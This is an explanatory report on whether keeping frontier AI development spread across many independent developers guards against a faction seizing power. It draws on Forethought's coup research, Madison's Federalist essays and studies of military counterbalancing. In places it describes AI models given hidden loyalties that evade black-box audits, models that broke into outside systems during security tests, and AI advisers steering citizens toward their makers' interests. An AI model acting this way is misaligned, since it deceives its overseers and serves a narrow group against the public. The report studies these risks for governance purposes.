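# Distributing frontier AI development as a safeguard against capture by a single faction

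## What capture means and the ways to organise frontier development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, reading contracts and planning experiments, whereas older systems each did one. Training a frontier model takes very large computing clusters and a lot of money, so few organisations attempt it. In this report, a developer is any organisation that does, whoever pays for the work.

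Only a few developers build frontier AI, so whoever controls one of them may gain power that nobody else can check. One proposed safeguard is to keep frontier development spread across many independent developers. Critics reply that more developers bring more misuse and accidents, and that competition pushes each developer to cut safety work.

### Factions, and how they might capture AI

A faction is any group, in government or in a company, that pursues its own power against the rights or interests of the rest. The word has had roughly this meaning in American politics since James Madison's Federalist No. 10 of 1787. Capture happens when a faction gains control of advanced AI that others can neither match nor effectively check. Control of a model is not capture if rivals have models about as good, because it then gives no decisive advantage, or if courts, legislators, employees or outside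 auditors can still stop the people in control.

Most of the worry concerns three groups: the executive, meaning a head of government and the armed forces and agencies under them; the leadership of an AI company; and a small group of insiders in a company, an agency or both. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes in detail how each might attempt capture, and names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely culprits.

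The executive could seize power by replacing people with AI. Even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, and any of them can refuse an order. AI systems that obeyed one leader would remove that obstacle. Forethought's researchers describe a scenario in which a head of state, amid rising tension with a rival power, pushes for military robots that follow the commander-in-chief, and nobody settles whether the robots should obey an order that breaks the law.

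Company leaders have a less visible method, which is to give a model a hidden loyalty, a concealed disposition to serve a particular person or group. A chief executive whose engineers were mostly AI systems could instruct them, without any human employee knowing, to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then build it into the generation after that.

Insiders could benefit from exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable models. They could ask for it on respectable grounds, such as security, and then use the models for weapons design, hacking or political strategy while everyone else had only weaker ones.

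These scenarios concern AI that surpasses the best human experts in such fields. In April 2025, Forethought described such AI as far beyond the systems of the day. The scenarios that depend on loyal machines also require armies and ministries to have deployed them. The researchers judged that having only one project would make a coup significantly more likely, but that a serious risk would remain even with several equally capable companies.

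### Four arrangements

A single project places all of a country's or an alliance's frontier development in one organisation, usually under government direction. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. Companies and universities did much of the work. DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory under contract. But one Army general, Leslie Groves, directed the whole project, and no contractor could sell the product or start a competing effort. An AI version would pool the computing power and researchers now divided among companies.

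An agency can also pay many organisations without merging them. The US Defense Department set up ARPA, the Advanced Research Projects Agency, in 1958 and later renamed it DARPA. The agency runs no laboratories of its own. A programme manager, usually hired for a few years, chooses a technical goal, invites proposals and selects companies, universities and institutes, known as performers, to carry out parts of the programme. Each performer's contract sets out the work, deadlines and payment, and the manager can decline to renew it. For the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, the agency hired the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman to build the switching computers, while university researchers worked out the rules their own machines would use to exchange data. Performers in such a programme share a funder but keep their own staff and management.

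In the United States, several private developers now raise their own funding in the markets. Anthropic and OpenAI draw on investors and paying customers, and Google and Meta can also draw on profits from their older businesses. No agency sets these developers' goals, but governments influence them as regulators and customers, and sometimes intervene more directly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the US government intervened twice in the five weeks before mid-July 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models.

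The fourth arrangement is open weights, in which a developer publishes a model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set during training. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run, study and further train the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send requests to servers that the developer or its partners control. Publishing weights cannot be undone. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies in favour of the practice, concedes that released weights leave the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

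Open weights differ in kind from the other three arrangements because the term describes what happens to a finished model, regardless of who paid to train it. A state project or a contractor could publish its model's weights. Amazon, a private company, did so with its Ergo model on 1 December 2026.

### Developers, users and weight-holders

Spreading or concentrating AI can refer to the number of organisations that train frontier models, the number of people who can use a given model, or the number who hold its weights. These numbers can change independently. In late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis' index, a leading measure of model capabilities, but only selected users could try it (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had launched at the top of the same index in June, and within a week Artificial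 Analysis (2026) listed it as unavailable. On both occasions, several developers were competing, but the public could not use the top-ranked model.

The reverse is possible too. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that a single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The researchers doubted that this openness would last. Competing companies have to sell their best products to survive, whereas a monopoly project would share its models only as a matter of policy, which whoever controlled the project could change.

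Users, weight-holders and developers also have different powers. A user can do what the provider's terms allow, until the provider or a government withdraws the service. Nobody can withdraw the model from a weight-holder, who can also remove its safeguards. But a weight-holder has a copy of only one model, which becomes outdated as newer ones appear, and only a developer can train its successor. So a country might have a billion users and still depend on two or three developers for new models.

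| Arrangement | Developers | Users | Weight-holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | One | Whomever the project admits | The project |
| Many performers, one agency | Several | Whomever the contracts allow | Performers, the agency or both, depending on the contracts |
| Private developers with closed models | Several | Customers, unless the developer or a government restricts access | Each developer, for its own models |
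| Open weights | One or more | Anyone with the hardware, or with access to a host | Anyone who downloads the file |

### The field in December 2026

Three American companies lead frontier AI development. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first on the Artificial Analysis index, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The order depends partly on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, and ranked Astra first. The order also changes quickly. At the start of September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and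 the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI. Eight weeks later, on a revised set of tests, Google was briefly first. Those seven are a reasonable count of the developers near the front, though counting only those able to take the lead would give a smaller number.

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and estimates of how far these models are behind the frontier depend on the measure used. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days, based on when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by that measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger, because developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Harder tests also make the gap look wider. When Artificial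 Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its index in October, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12.

### Why the question is live

Calls to centralise frontier AI development have been part of American policy debate since 2024. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI. Forethought replied within weeks that the merits were very unclear, but its tentative best guess was that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. By 2026 the debate had extended to state ownership. In June, Adam Thierer argued against state control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman took the opposite side in *We Need to Nationalize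 the AI Companies* (2026).

The dispute sharpened in July 2026, when the heads of the leading companies published competing programmes within two weeks. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* framed the issue as whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it. The issue had become urgent because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that some of their advanced models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and because Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed at about the frontier level.

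On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test models before release. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), it would resemble FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American securities firms under federal oversight, and developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The open-weights letter followed on 24 July, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied support for it. By early August, Willison counted 235 companies among its signers, including OpenAI (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signers warned that a few closed models would become single points of failure and leave a critical technology in the hands of a few providers.

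Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July in a company statement, opposing a ban on open weights but asking for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The next day, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for giving everyone "personal superintelligence", a case that Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* makes at length. Also on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development, though it did not call for an immediate slowdown.

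These programmes do not form two clear camps. Willison noted that OpenAI backed the open-weights letter as a company, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier". "Spread" and "contain" also refer to different things in different documents. The open letter is about who holds the weights. Zuckerberg's essay is mostly about who uses the models. Meta plans free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power, a service that could reach the whole world while one company kept the weights. Amodei's main fear is about who develops the models, specifically that an authoritarian government will have the most powerful one. According to the Anthropic statement, whether the weights are open is irrelevant to that danger. None of the five documents proposes a single project.

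The wider debate has five main positions. Supporters of many independent developers argue that capture is difficult when several developers have comparable capabilities, and that rivals have both the skill and the motive to expose abuse. Advocates of polycentric governance want many decision centres that are formally independent but take account of one another under shared rules. Those who favour one project, or very few, fear concentrated power less than they fear the spread of dangerous capabilities and racing, in which developers cut safety work to avoid falling behind. They would try to restrain concentrated power from within. Proponents of wide access think the best protection is for people to be able to use capable models themselves, whoever trained them. Others would subject every developer to mandatory tests, audits and limits on use, however many developers there are.

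## The case for many independent developers

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described the danger that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal can stop a seizure of power. Supporters of many independent developers start from this danger. If it came about, a country would need some other restraint, and rival developers with their own AI could be one.

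### Why coups have needed people

Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though mature democracies rarely had one. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, Davidson explained in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that soldiers do not want to fight each other and, if they must, want to be on the winning side. So the plotters' main task is to convince each unit that the others have already joined, which is why they capture radio stations and announce that they have won. A tenth of an army can be enough if the rest cannot tell what their comrades think.

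Plotters also need cooperation after they take power. Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where a military government met so much discontent that it handed power back. Elected leaders who dismantle a democracy from the inside, as in Venezuela, need a broad coalition of supporters and a cause those supporters can believe in. Most US soldiers would probably refuse to help a president break the law, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be.

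AI could make much of this cooperation unnecessary. Forethought's researchers estimate that by 2030 a leading AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, if AI by then uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does. They give the example of a private army. Building one today takes many workers and a long time, so somebody notices. Automated laboratories and factories could build one faster, with no employees to report it.

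The report's three risk factors are AI workforces loyal to institutional leaders, hidden loyalties and exclusive access. Heads of state can arrange a loyal workforce most easily, because they can ask for it openly. Soldiers already answer to a commander-in-chief, and Davidson told AXRP that a line-by-line reading of the US Constitution might not rule out robots that obeyed only the president. Company leaders have no such authority over an army, so they would need a hidden loyalty, which is technically harder. They would have to fool outside auditors and their own staff, and if somebody had kept a copy of the model, a test invented five years later could still expose them.

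A company always has exclusive access to its unreleased models, whereas a head of state would have to intervene in development to get it. Exclusive access also helps with the other methods. Someone with far better AI than everyone else could use it to plan how to get loyal systems into the army, or to design a hidden loyalty that weaker auditors could not find. The number of developers matters most for exclusive access. Forethought's researchers argue that if everyone had capable models, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could use their own models to resist.

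### What rivals contribute

Hadshar and Davidson made the case for rival developers in Forethought's paper on a single Western project, published in December 2024 and updated the following March. They asked how power would shift if several developers merged into one.

Merging frontier developers into a single project would deprive it of its best-informed critics. Few people outside a frontier developer understand its models well enough to spot malpractice, and most who do are employed by competitors, who also have a motive to expose it. A single project would know far more than any outsider about how to build a hidden loyalty into a model and how to detect one, so in practice it would have to audit itself, perhaps using AI systems with the same loyalty. Competition also gives each developer a reason to prove that its models serve their users and do not quietly favour the company.

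Davidson told AXRP that two separate developers would supply much of the benefit of having many, because each could use its own model to audit the other's. In an army, one developer's system might control a robot while the other's had the power to shut it down. This works only if the two models do not share a loyalty. Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that hidden loyalties are uncorrelated across AI companies, so one company's model can verify another's. That is plausible when the culprit is a chief executive, who can tamper with one company's training but not a competitor's, and less plausible when a foreign intelligence service has broken into several companies.

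Merging developers would also remove the commercial pressure to sell the best models. Forethought's researchers expected this to matter a great deal because they were considering future systems that would give users far more power than chatbots do. If several developers sold such systems, legislators, courts, newspapers and ordinary companies could use AI nearly as good as the developers' own.

Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* that having many independent developers would strengthen outsiders' bargaining position. Customers with a choice of suppliers could insist on strong evidence that a model had no hidden loyalty to its developer. Davidson extended the point to other countries in an interview with AXRP. He argued that American companies competing for foreign customers drive down the price of AI abroad, whereas a dictator who controlled them all could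 make them charge as much as the rest of the world could pay.

Competitive pressure to sell AI should do more to spread skills such as political strategy or legal analysis than hacking. Forethought's coup report predicts that developers will withhold the most dangerous capabilities, such as weapons research and advanced hacking, for safety reasons, and will use even their safer models internally for months before releasing them. Protection against hacking therefore comes from rivals having developed the skill in-house. A second company that can find the same weaknesses in military software can warn the army about them, even if neither company sells the tool.

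Having several developers would also create more centres of power outside government. Each would have less money, computing power and staff than a merged project, and each could resist the others. Cotton-Barratt adds that people behave well partly because others reward good behaviour and punish bad, and that over time this shapes what people want. Someone powerful enough to ignore everyone else escapes these pressures and hears less criticism. Several strong developers can punish one that behaves badly, along with anyone who fails to join in the punishment. Cotton-Barratt made the essay deliberately one-sided to draw attention to the dangers of a single project, and did not try to weigh them against the benefits.

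The arms industry offers a partial precedent. Davidson told AXRP's host that weapons manufacturers do not stage coups because they lack soldiers to use the weapons and because several manufacturers would all have to collude. With autonomous weapons and only one AI developer, neither obstacle would remain. Having several suppliers is not a complete safeguard, though. Davidson reckons that a coup might succeed with a tenth of the military's AI systems secretly loyal to the plotters, provided that the rest did nothing in a crisis. The other systems would therefore need both instructions to intervene and the ability to do so.

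Finally, each of several developers would be less closely tied to the executive than a single project would be, because a president and their government can pay close attention to only a limited number of organisations. Forethought's researchers expect that this attention would lead a single project into a close partnership with the government, which would give the project access to the state's other resources and make the two less independent of each other.

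*The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a firm is easier to seize the more automated it is, because it depends less on employees who might refuse to work for the new owners. The post also warns that a government which forces its way into AI development may become the main centre of power. A president who wanted to take over five developers would have to seize each one, which would probably bring more publicity and more lawsuits than a single takeover.

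### When one rival is enough and when all must act

Some of these checks need only one rival to act. One competitor can expose a fraud by finding and publishing the evidence, or break a monopoly on a capability by selling a model that matches it. Other checks work only if every rival acts. If one developer refuses to sell a government a model for some abusive purpose, the government can go to another, so refusal stops the government only if every developer with a good enough model refuses.

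Adding rivals strengthens a check that needs only one of them to act and weakens a check that needs all of them to act. Suppose five rivals decide independently, and each has a 30% chance of acting. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, while the chance that all five act is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of rivals.

| Number of rivals | At least one acts | All of them act |
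|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.0006% |

Five rivals would each have to refuse about 87% of the time to have an even chance of all refusing. The case for many developers is therefore strong against concealment or hoarding, but weak against a powerful customer who can go to another developer when one refuses. The same calculation applies to harmful acts. If one careless release is enough to give a dangerous capability to people who would misuse it, each extra developer adds to the risk.

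These figures depend heavily on the developers acting independently. If all five rivals copied the largest one, both probabilities would be 30%. Copying makes exposure less likely, because five companies that share a blind spot or a fear of the government are not much better than one. But it makes joint refusal far more likely, so people who worry about refusal tend to want laws or common contract terms that bind every developer at once.

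Even when one rival is enough to supply information and an alternative, other institutions have to make use of them. A company that accuses a competitor of fraud stands to profit if people believe it, so courts, regulators and customers will want proof.

### How rivals could fail

Rivals might collude, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that a small number of projects could end up acting much like one. In theory, secret collusion should be hard to sustain, because any participant can reveal it. Interests that rivals openly share are harder to guard against. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's 2025 profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, contains a fictional scenario in which two leading AI companies want to merge. Citizens ask their AI advisers whether the merger is a good idea, but most of the advisers run on one of the two companies' models, and they argue persuasively in favour.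 The companies do not need to conspire, because both gain from the merger.

Suppliers can also be less separate than they look. If several weapons makers all design their systems with one developer's AI, that developer could subvert every system, so Forethought's researchers want the underlying AI to come from several developers as well. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they depend on the same thing. The shared weakness can also arise by accident. AI systems that design many weapons in a hurry may reuse the same software, and one flaw in it would then let a hacker into all of them.

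A harder problem is that rivals may be unable to inspect one another's models. Auditors looking for a hidden loyalty would ideally have the model's weights, training data and training code, which no company wants to give to a competitor. Outsiders mostly have to test a model by sending it requests and studying the answers, an approach known as black-box auditing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, reports that researchers can already train open-weight models to have hidden loyalties that black-box audits miss. These are proofs of concept, far from a loyalty that could survive inside an army's systems, but they are evidence that buying access to a model may not be enough for a competitor to find a hidden loyalty.

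Defenders of distributed development reply that a rival's model that monitors another in use, or controls its off-switch, can stop harmful actions even if no one has found the hidden loyalty behind them. They add that independent auditors could have the access that competitors lack. Davidson suggested on AXRP that developers deposit copies of their weights in a secure facility, so that people could examine them years later with better tools. The prospect of such an examination might deter a leader from trying to install a hidden loyalty. Banerjee adds that a hidden loyalty might plausibly serve only a few people, so investigators can check them all, and that they need to catch a given person's scheme only once. Deposited weights and independent audits would also help guard against a single project, but rivals add a second group of experts who could interpret an audit's findings.

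More developers also mean more leaders who could attempt capture. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer's leader has a 5% chance of attempting capture, and that an attempt succeeds unless a rival acts. A single project has no rivals, so the risk is 5%. With six developers, any attempt faces five rivals. If each rival has a 30% chance of acting, at least one acts 83% of the time, but six leaders might attempt capture, so the overall risk is again about 5%. With two developers, it is about 7%. If each rival instead has a 50% chance of acting, the risk with six developers falls below 1%. On these assumptions, having a few rivals who seldom act does not reduce the risk, and making rivals likely to act reduces it more than adding another developer does.

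Leaders of rival projects would probably be less tempted to seize power than the leader of a single project, which strengthens the case for rivals. Forethought's researchers think that many people who might seize power would do so only if they happened to have an easy opportunity, and the leader of a single project would have a much easier one. Cotton-Barratt's argument about social pressure supports the same conclusion. Leaders also have strong reasons to stop one another. 80,000 Hours observes that most powerful people would lose out if a rival gained control, and expects them to fight hard to keep what they have.

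Adding developers does not add attempts at capture by the executive, because a country has one head of state however many developers it has. But a head of state can often act openly and claim legal authority, which leaves rival developers with less to expose. They can still refuse to cooperate, but this works only if every developer refuses. Davidson conceded in an interview with AXRP that if there were only a few companies, they might have little bargaining power against an executive that demanded models without safeguards.

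Some critics doubt that rivals restrain each other. One commenter on *AI centralization and the One Ring* argued that OpenAI had acted against its own charter without other centres of power stopping it, and saw little point in debating the theory when it was failing in practice. This example is evidence against the claim that competitors punish bad behaviour, but it has less bearing on the claim that they prevent monopoly, because OpenAI's competitors did catch up with its models, and Anthropic's best now ranks above OpenAI's. Another commenter expected the first developer to reach superintelligence to leave everyone else behind, so rivals would be no help when they were needed most. A third thought an oligopoly more likely.

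Another kind of concentration of power might arise no matter how many developers there are. If AI replaces most human work, income will shift from workers to whoever owns the AI, and governments that no longer depend on taxing workers will have less reason to serve them. 80,000 Hours describes how this could leave most people without political influence even if nobody staged a coup. Competition would lower the price of AI and might spread its benefits, but the owners of six developers could still be a very small group.

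### How confident the proponents are

In what they present as a rough research note, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively argue against centralising frontier AI development in a single project. They worry that it would concentrate power, and they doubt that it would do much to reduce racing or the theft of models. They are more confident that its merits are unclear than that it would be bad, and they say no one should be very confident that it would be good.

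The case also depends on whether rules could restrain a single project. Its charter could limit its political spending, make its risk assessments public and keep it at some distance from the government. Forethought's researchers had seen no plan they considered nearly robust enough, and asked what would stop such a project from ignoring its rules once it had enormous power. They said a convincing design could change their minds.

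A different view of the other dangers could also change the conclusion. The researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, at under 10%, lower than many people who study it. Someone who thought the chance was much higher, and that a single project would reduce it, could accept everything they say about power and still want to centralise. Davidson later told the AXRP podcast that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, and that the chance of a takeover by AI itself was roughly the same, though he called the coup estimate "very made up". Because the two estimates are so close, a modest change in either could reverse the conclusion.

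Forethought's researchers disputed the view that a single project is inevitable, which would leave little point in defending rivals. The rising cost of training models does push towards fewer developers, but they saw no reason why it should leave only one. If a technology's revenue is more than twice its development cost, two companies can split the market and both profit. Antitrust law also works against monopolies, and a government that wants a say in development can get it through contracts, without merging the companies.

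Hadshar and Davidson concluded that how well either arrangement was designed mattered more than the choice between a single project and several developers. In August 2025, Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a carefully designed single project could carry less risk of a coup than the situation at the time, when very little constrained the companies or an executive branch that wanted their models. Davidson thought several developers under good regulation would be safer still. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Qureshi, Hadshar also wanted more than one branch of government to have the best AI, and said people could draw on centuries of thought about checks and balances.

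## Separation of powers and polycentric governance applied to AI

The case for many developers draws on two older theories. James Madison set out one of them in *The Federalist*, the newspaper essays of 1787 and 1788 that defended the proposed US Constitution. The other, polycentric governance, began with a 1961 article about American cities. Both explain how independent holders of power can restrain one another or cooperate, and neither assumes that having many of them is enough.

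### Why Madison wanted many factions

In *The Federalist 10* (1787), Madison defined faction to include majorities as well as minorities. He thought that abolishing liberty would remove the causes of faction but do more harm than faction itself, and that people who differed in abilities and property would never all hold the same opinions. He concluded that a constitution could only control the effects of faction.

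Madison thought a minority faction might obstruct the government and even "convulse the society", but the majority could vote it down. Majority factions worried him far more, because voting gives no protection against them. His remedy was a large republic. With more parties and interests, a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing others, and if it does, its members will find it harder to recognize their strength and act together. He added that people with a dishonest purpose trust each other less when more of them must agree.

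AI capture would usually be the work of a minority, such as a president with a few aides or a chief executive with a few engineers, so Madison's main argument, which concerns majority factions, does not cover it. He expected minority factions to be outvoted, but a vote restrains them only if officials and soldiers carry out the result, and obedient AI could replace those people. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper that argues against a race to superintelligence, describes the outcome as a catastrophic failure of checks and balances, in which liberal democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of the few people in control.

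Madison's remark about distrust applies better. A plot that needs the leaders of five developers is harder to keep secret than one that needs only one leader. But AI also reduces the number of other people each leader would have to trust.

In Federalist No. 10, Madison wanted enough representatives to guard against "the cabals of a few" but not so many as to cause "the confusion of a multitude". Similar reasoning would favour having five AI developers over one, without favouring fifty over five.

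### The means and the motive to resist

Madison's essays on the branches of government are more useful for AI than his essay on factions, because they concern small groups of powerful people. Opponents of the Constitution complained that it mixed legislative, executive and judicial power. In *The Federalist 47* (1788), Madison agreed that tyranny meant the accumulation of all three in the same hands, "whether of one, a few or many", even if those who held them were elected. But he read Montesquieu, the French theorist whom the critics cited, as allowing partial overlap and objecting only when the same people held the whole of two powers. The British king, for example, could veto a law but could not make one alone.

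*The Federalist 48* (1788) goes further and argues that some overlap is necessary. Without it, the limits in a constitution are only "parchment barriers". Virginia's constitution had declared the three departments separate, yet judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay. Madison quoted Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, who reported that the legislature had taken over decisions that belonged to the courts and was habitually directing the executive. Jefferson did not think the legislature's size made this safer, writing that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one". Madison also thought that Pennsylvania's multi-member executive took unauthorised steps more freely because no individual bore the responsibility.

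In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison argues that each branch of government should have "a will of its own", with little say in who staffs the others and little dependence on them for salaries. Its members need legal powers to resist encroachment by the other branches and personal reasons to use them. He thought the legislature tends to dominate a republic, so he would divide it into two houses chosen in different ways and strengthen the executive with a veto. Federalism gives a "double security", because the people divide power between national and state governments, each with separate branches.

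Rival AI developers have a strong motive to resist one another but little power to do so. A company can profit from exposing a competitor's misconduct, as in Madison's plan to make ambition counteract ambition, but it has no legal power to inspect the competitor's models or stop their use. Its independence from the executive also depends on where its money comes from, just as the independence of Virginia's judges did.

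### Parallel rivals and separate functions

Branches of government do different jobs, and using state power against someone usually takes several of them. Congress passes a law, the president signs it, an agency enforces it and a court can refuse to apply it. Even within the legislature, both of Madison's two houses have to pass a bill. AI developers all do the same job, so if Google declines to build a model for some abusive purpose, Anthropic does not need Google's permission to build it.

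Separating functions can stop far more abuse of AI than adding rival developers. If an abusive order has to pass four separate bodies, each of which independently stops it half the time, one order in 16 gets through. Five rival developers that each refused half the time would stop only one order in 32, because all of them would have to refuse. But separating functions also blocks more harmless projects. If each of the four bodies blocks 10% of them by mistake, together they block about a third.

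Rival developers look more like the states in Madison's federal system, which also do similar jobs side by side. Madison expected that a factious leader might "kindle a flame" in one state but fail to spread it to the others. He could rely on borders, because a state's laws apply only within its territory. But a developer's model works anywhere people can connect to it or have the hardware to run it, so a captured developer could do harm far beyond its own customers.

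Rival companies working in parallel can each gain a veto if a system is designed to need all of their work. In Davidson's army robot, the companies that supply the controls and the off-switch still compete for contracts, but they have different functions within the robot, so the plotters would need both.

### What a true separation would divide

Applying Madison's principle to AI would mean dividing five functions among different holders: training models, supplying computing power, evaluating models, deploying them and ordering a halt. Today one company can hold most of these. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains and tests its Gemini models, and sells access to them. The table lists what a separate holder of each function could block, and how a determined faction might get around that block.

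| Function | What its holder could block | How a faction might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The building of a new model | Improve an existing model, or give it more computing power in use |
| Computing power | Training and large-scale use | Find another supplier |
| Evaluation | Release, if the law requires a pass | Use the model internally without releasing it |
| Deployment | Use by an army, an agency or the public | Deploy through another organisation |
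| Power to halt | Any of these activities in an emergency | Move the weights to hardware beyond the holder's reach |

Several recent papers propose separating powers over AI. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) makes developers responsible for training, safety testing and documentation, and makes the organisations that deploy AI responsible for local monitoring, human oversight and impact assessment. Regulators and legal institutions handle standards, liability and enforcement, while the public supplies criticism and democratic pressure. Because developers would test their own models, this scheme conflicts with the rule that nobody should judge their own cause, which Madison extended to legislatures.

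*Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would separate evaluation from development more completely. Governments would fund companies that only design, test and certify safeguards and never develop AGI themselves. These companies would have no model of their own to favour, but they would depend on the government for their income, so they might be a better check on developers than on the executive.

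An evaluator also needs resources. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes a framework for judging evaluation arrangements by power, access, adequacy and independence. Evaluators need computing power to run tests and access to the models, which may be limited to inputs and outputs or may include internal workings. An evaluator that must ask a developer for both computing power and access is in much the same position as Virginia's judges, even if the law declares it independent.

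Other boundaries between functions, such as the one between training a model and running it (inference), may not last. Most proposals to govern AI through its hardware concentrate on training, because regulators assume that dangerous capabilities mainly arise there. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that models can also improve through fine-tuning and through more computing power during inference. Monitors can currently tell training from inference by their patterns of computation, but this may become harder as the two converge. Developers could then gain dangerous capabilities without the consent of a body that can veto only training.

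*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises, and proposes a federal, polycentric system of checks among the four. It distinguishes five kinds of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. It calls AI an actor because of what AI does in society, without claiming that AI is a person. The scheme's weakness against capture is that AI may not be a separate actor. A model with a hidden loyalty would add to the power of whoever it served, so a balance among four actors could in practice be among three, with one much stronger than it looked.

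The power to halt AI development is the most dangerous function to give a single body. Madison worried that an executive with an absolute veto over laws might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it in a crisis. A body that could stop every developer might likewise hesitate while a risk built up slowly, and a president who controlled it could shut down every developer except a loyal one. New York had a milder arrangement, described in the editors' note to *The Federalist 47*, in which a council of the governor and judges could reject a bill but two-thirds of each house could override it. A comparable rule for AI might make any halt lapse after a set time unless a court or legislature confirmed it.

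None of these divisions requires many developers. A single project could have separate trainers, evaluators and data-centre operators, each with its own funding and leadership, and some proposals combine one training body with many sellers. Madison's essays on the separation of powers are therefore as useful to designers of a single project as to its opponents. The opponents' best argument from the essays is the warning that written limits on power, which Madison called "parchment barriers", are not enough. Whoever set up the separate parts of a single project might also be able to reorganise them, whereas independent companies would remain as a further safeguard if the separation failed.

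### Evidence from rival armed forces

Madison's essays rest on a few constitutions and a theory of human motives. Research on coups offers more systematic evidence of what happens when parallel organisations can restrain one another. Many rulers protect themselves from their own armies by keeping presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside military command, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing.

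De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) studied the effects of counterbalancing using 16 case studies and cross-national data on state security forces over time. Her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) uses cases from Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, and a dataset that covers 110 countries over fifty years, according to a summary from the Austrian Academy of Sciences. Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg called the book the most comprehensive account to date of whether counterbalancing works.

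| Outcome | De Bruin's finding |
|---|---|
| Success of coup attempts | Less likely where the ruler has counterweights to the army |
| Number of coup attempts | No fewer, and the odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new force |
| Civil war | A coup attempt is more likely to escalate into one |

De Bruin also examined why coup attempts fail. She found that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. An earlier study, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which used a global sample from 1961 to 2000, had predicted that it would work by making it harder for soldiers to organise a plot. Her evidence supports Madison's argument in *The Federalist 51*, about motives to resist, more than his argument in *The Federalist 10*, about the difficulty of acting together. This suggests that a second AI developer is most valuable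 if its leaders would lose heavily from a rival's coup and know that they would.

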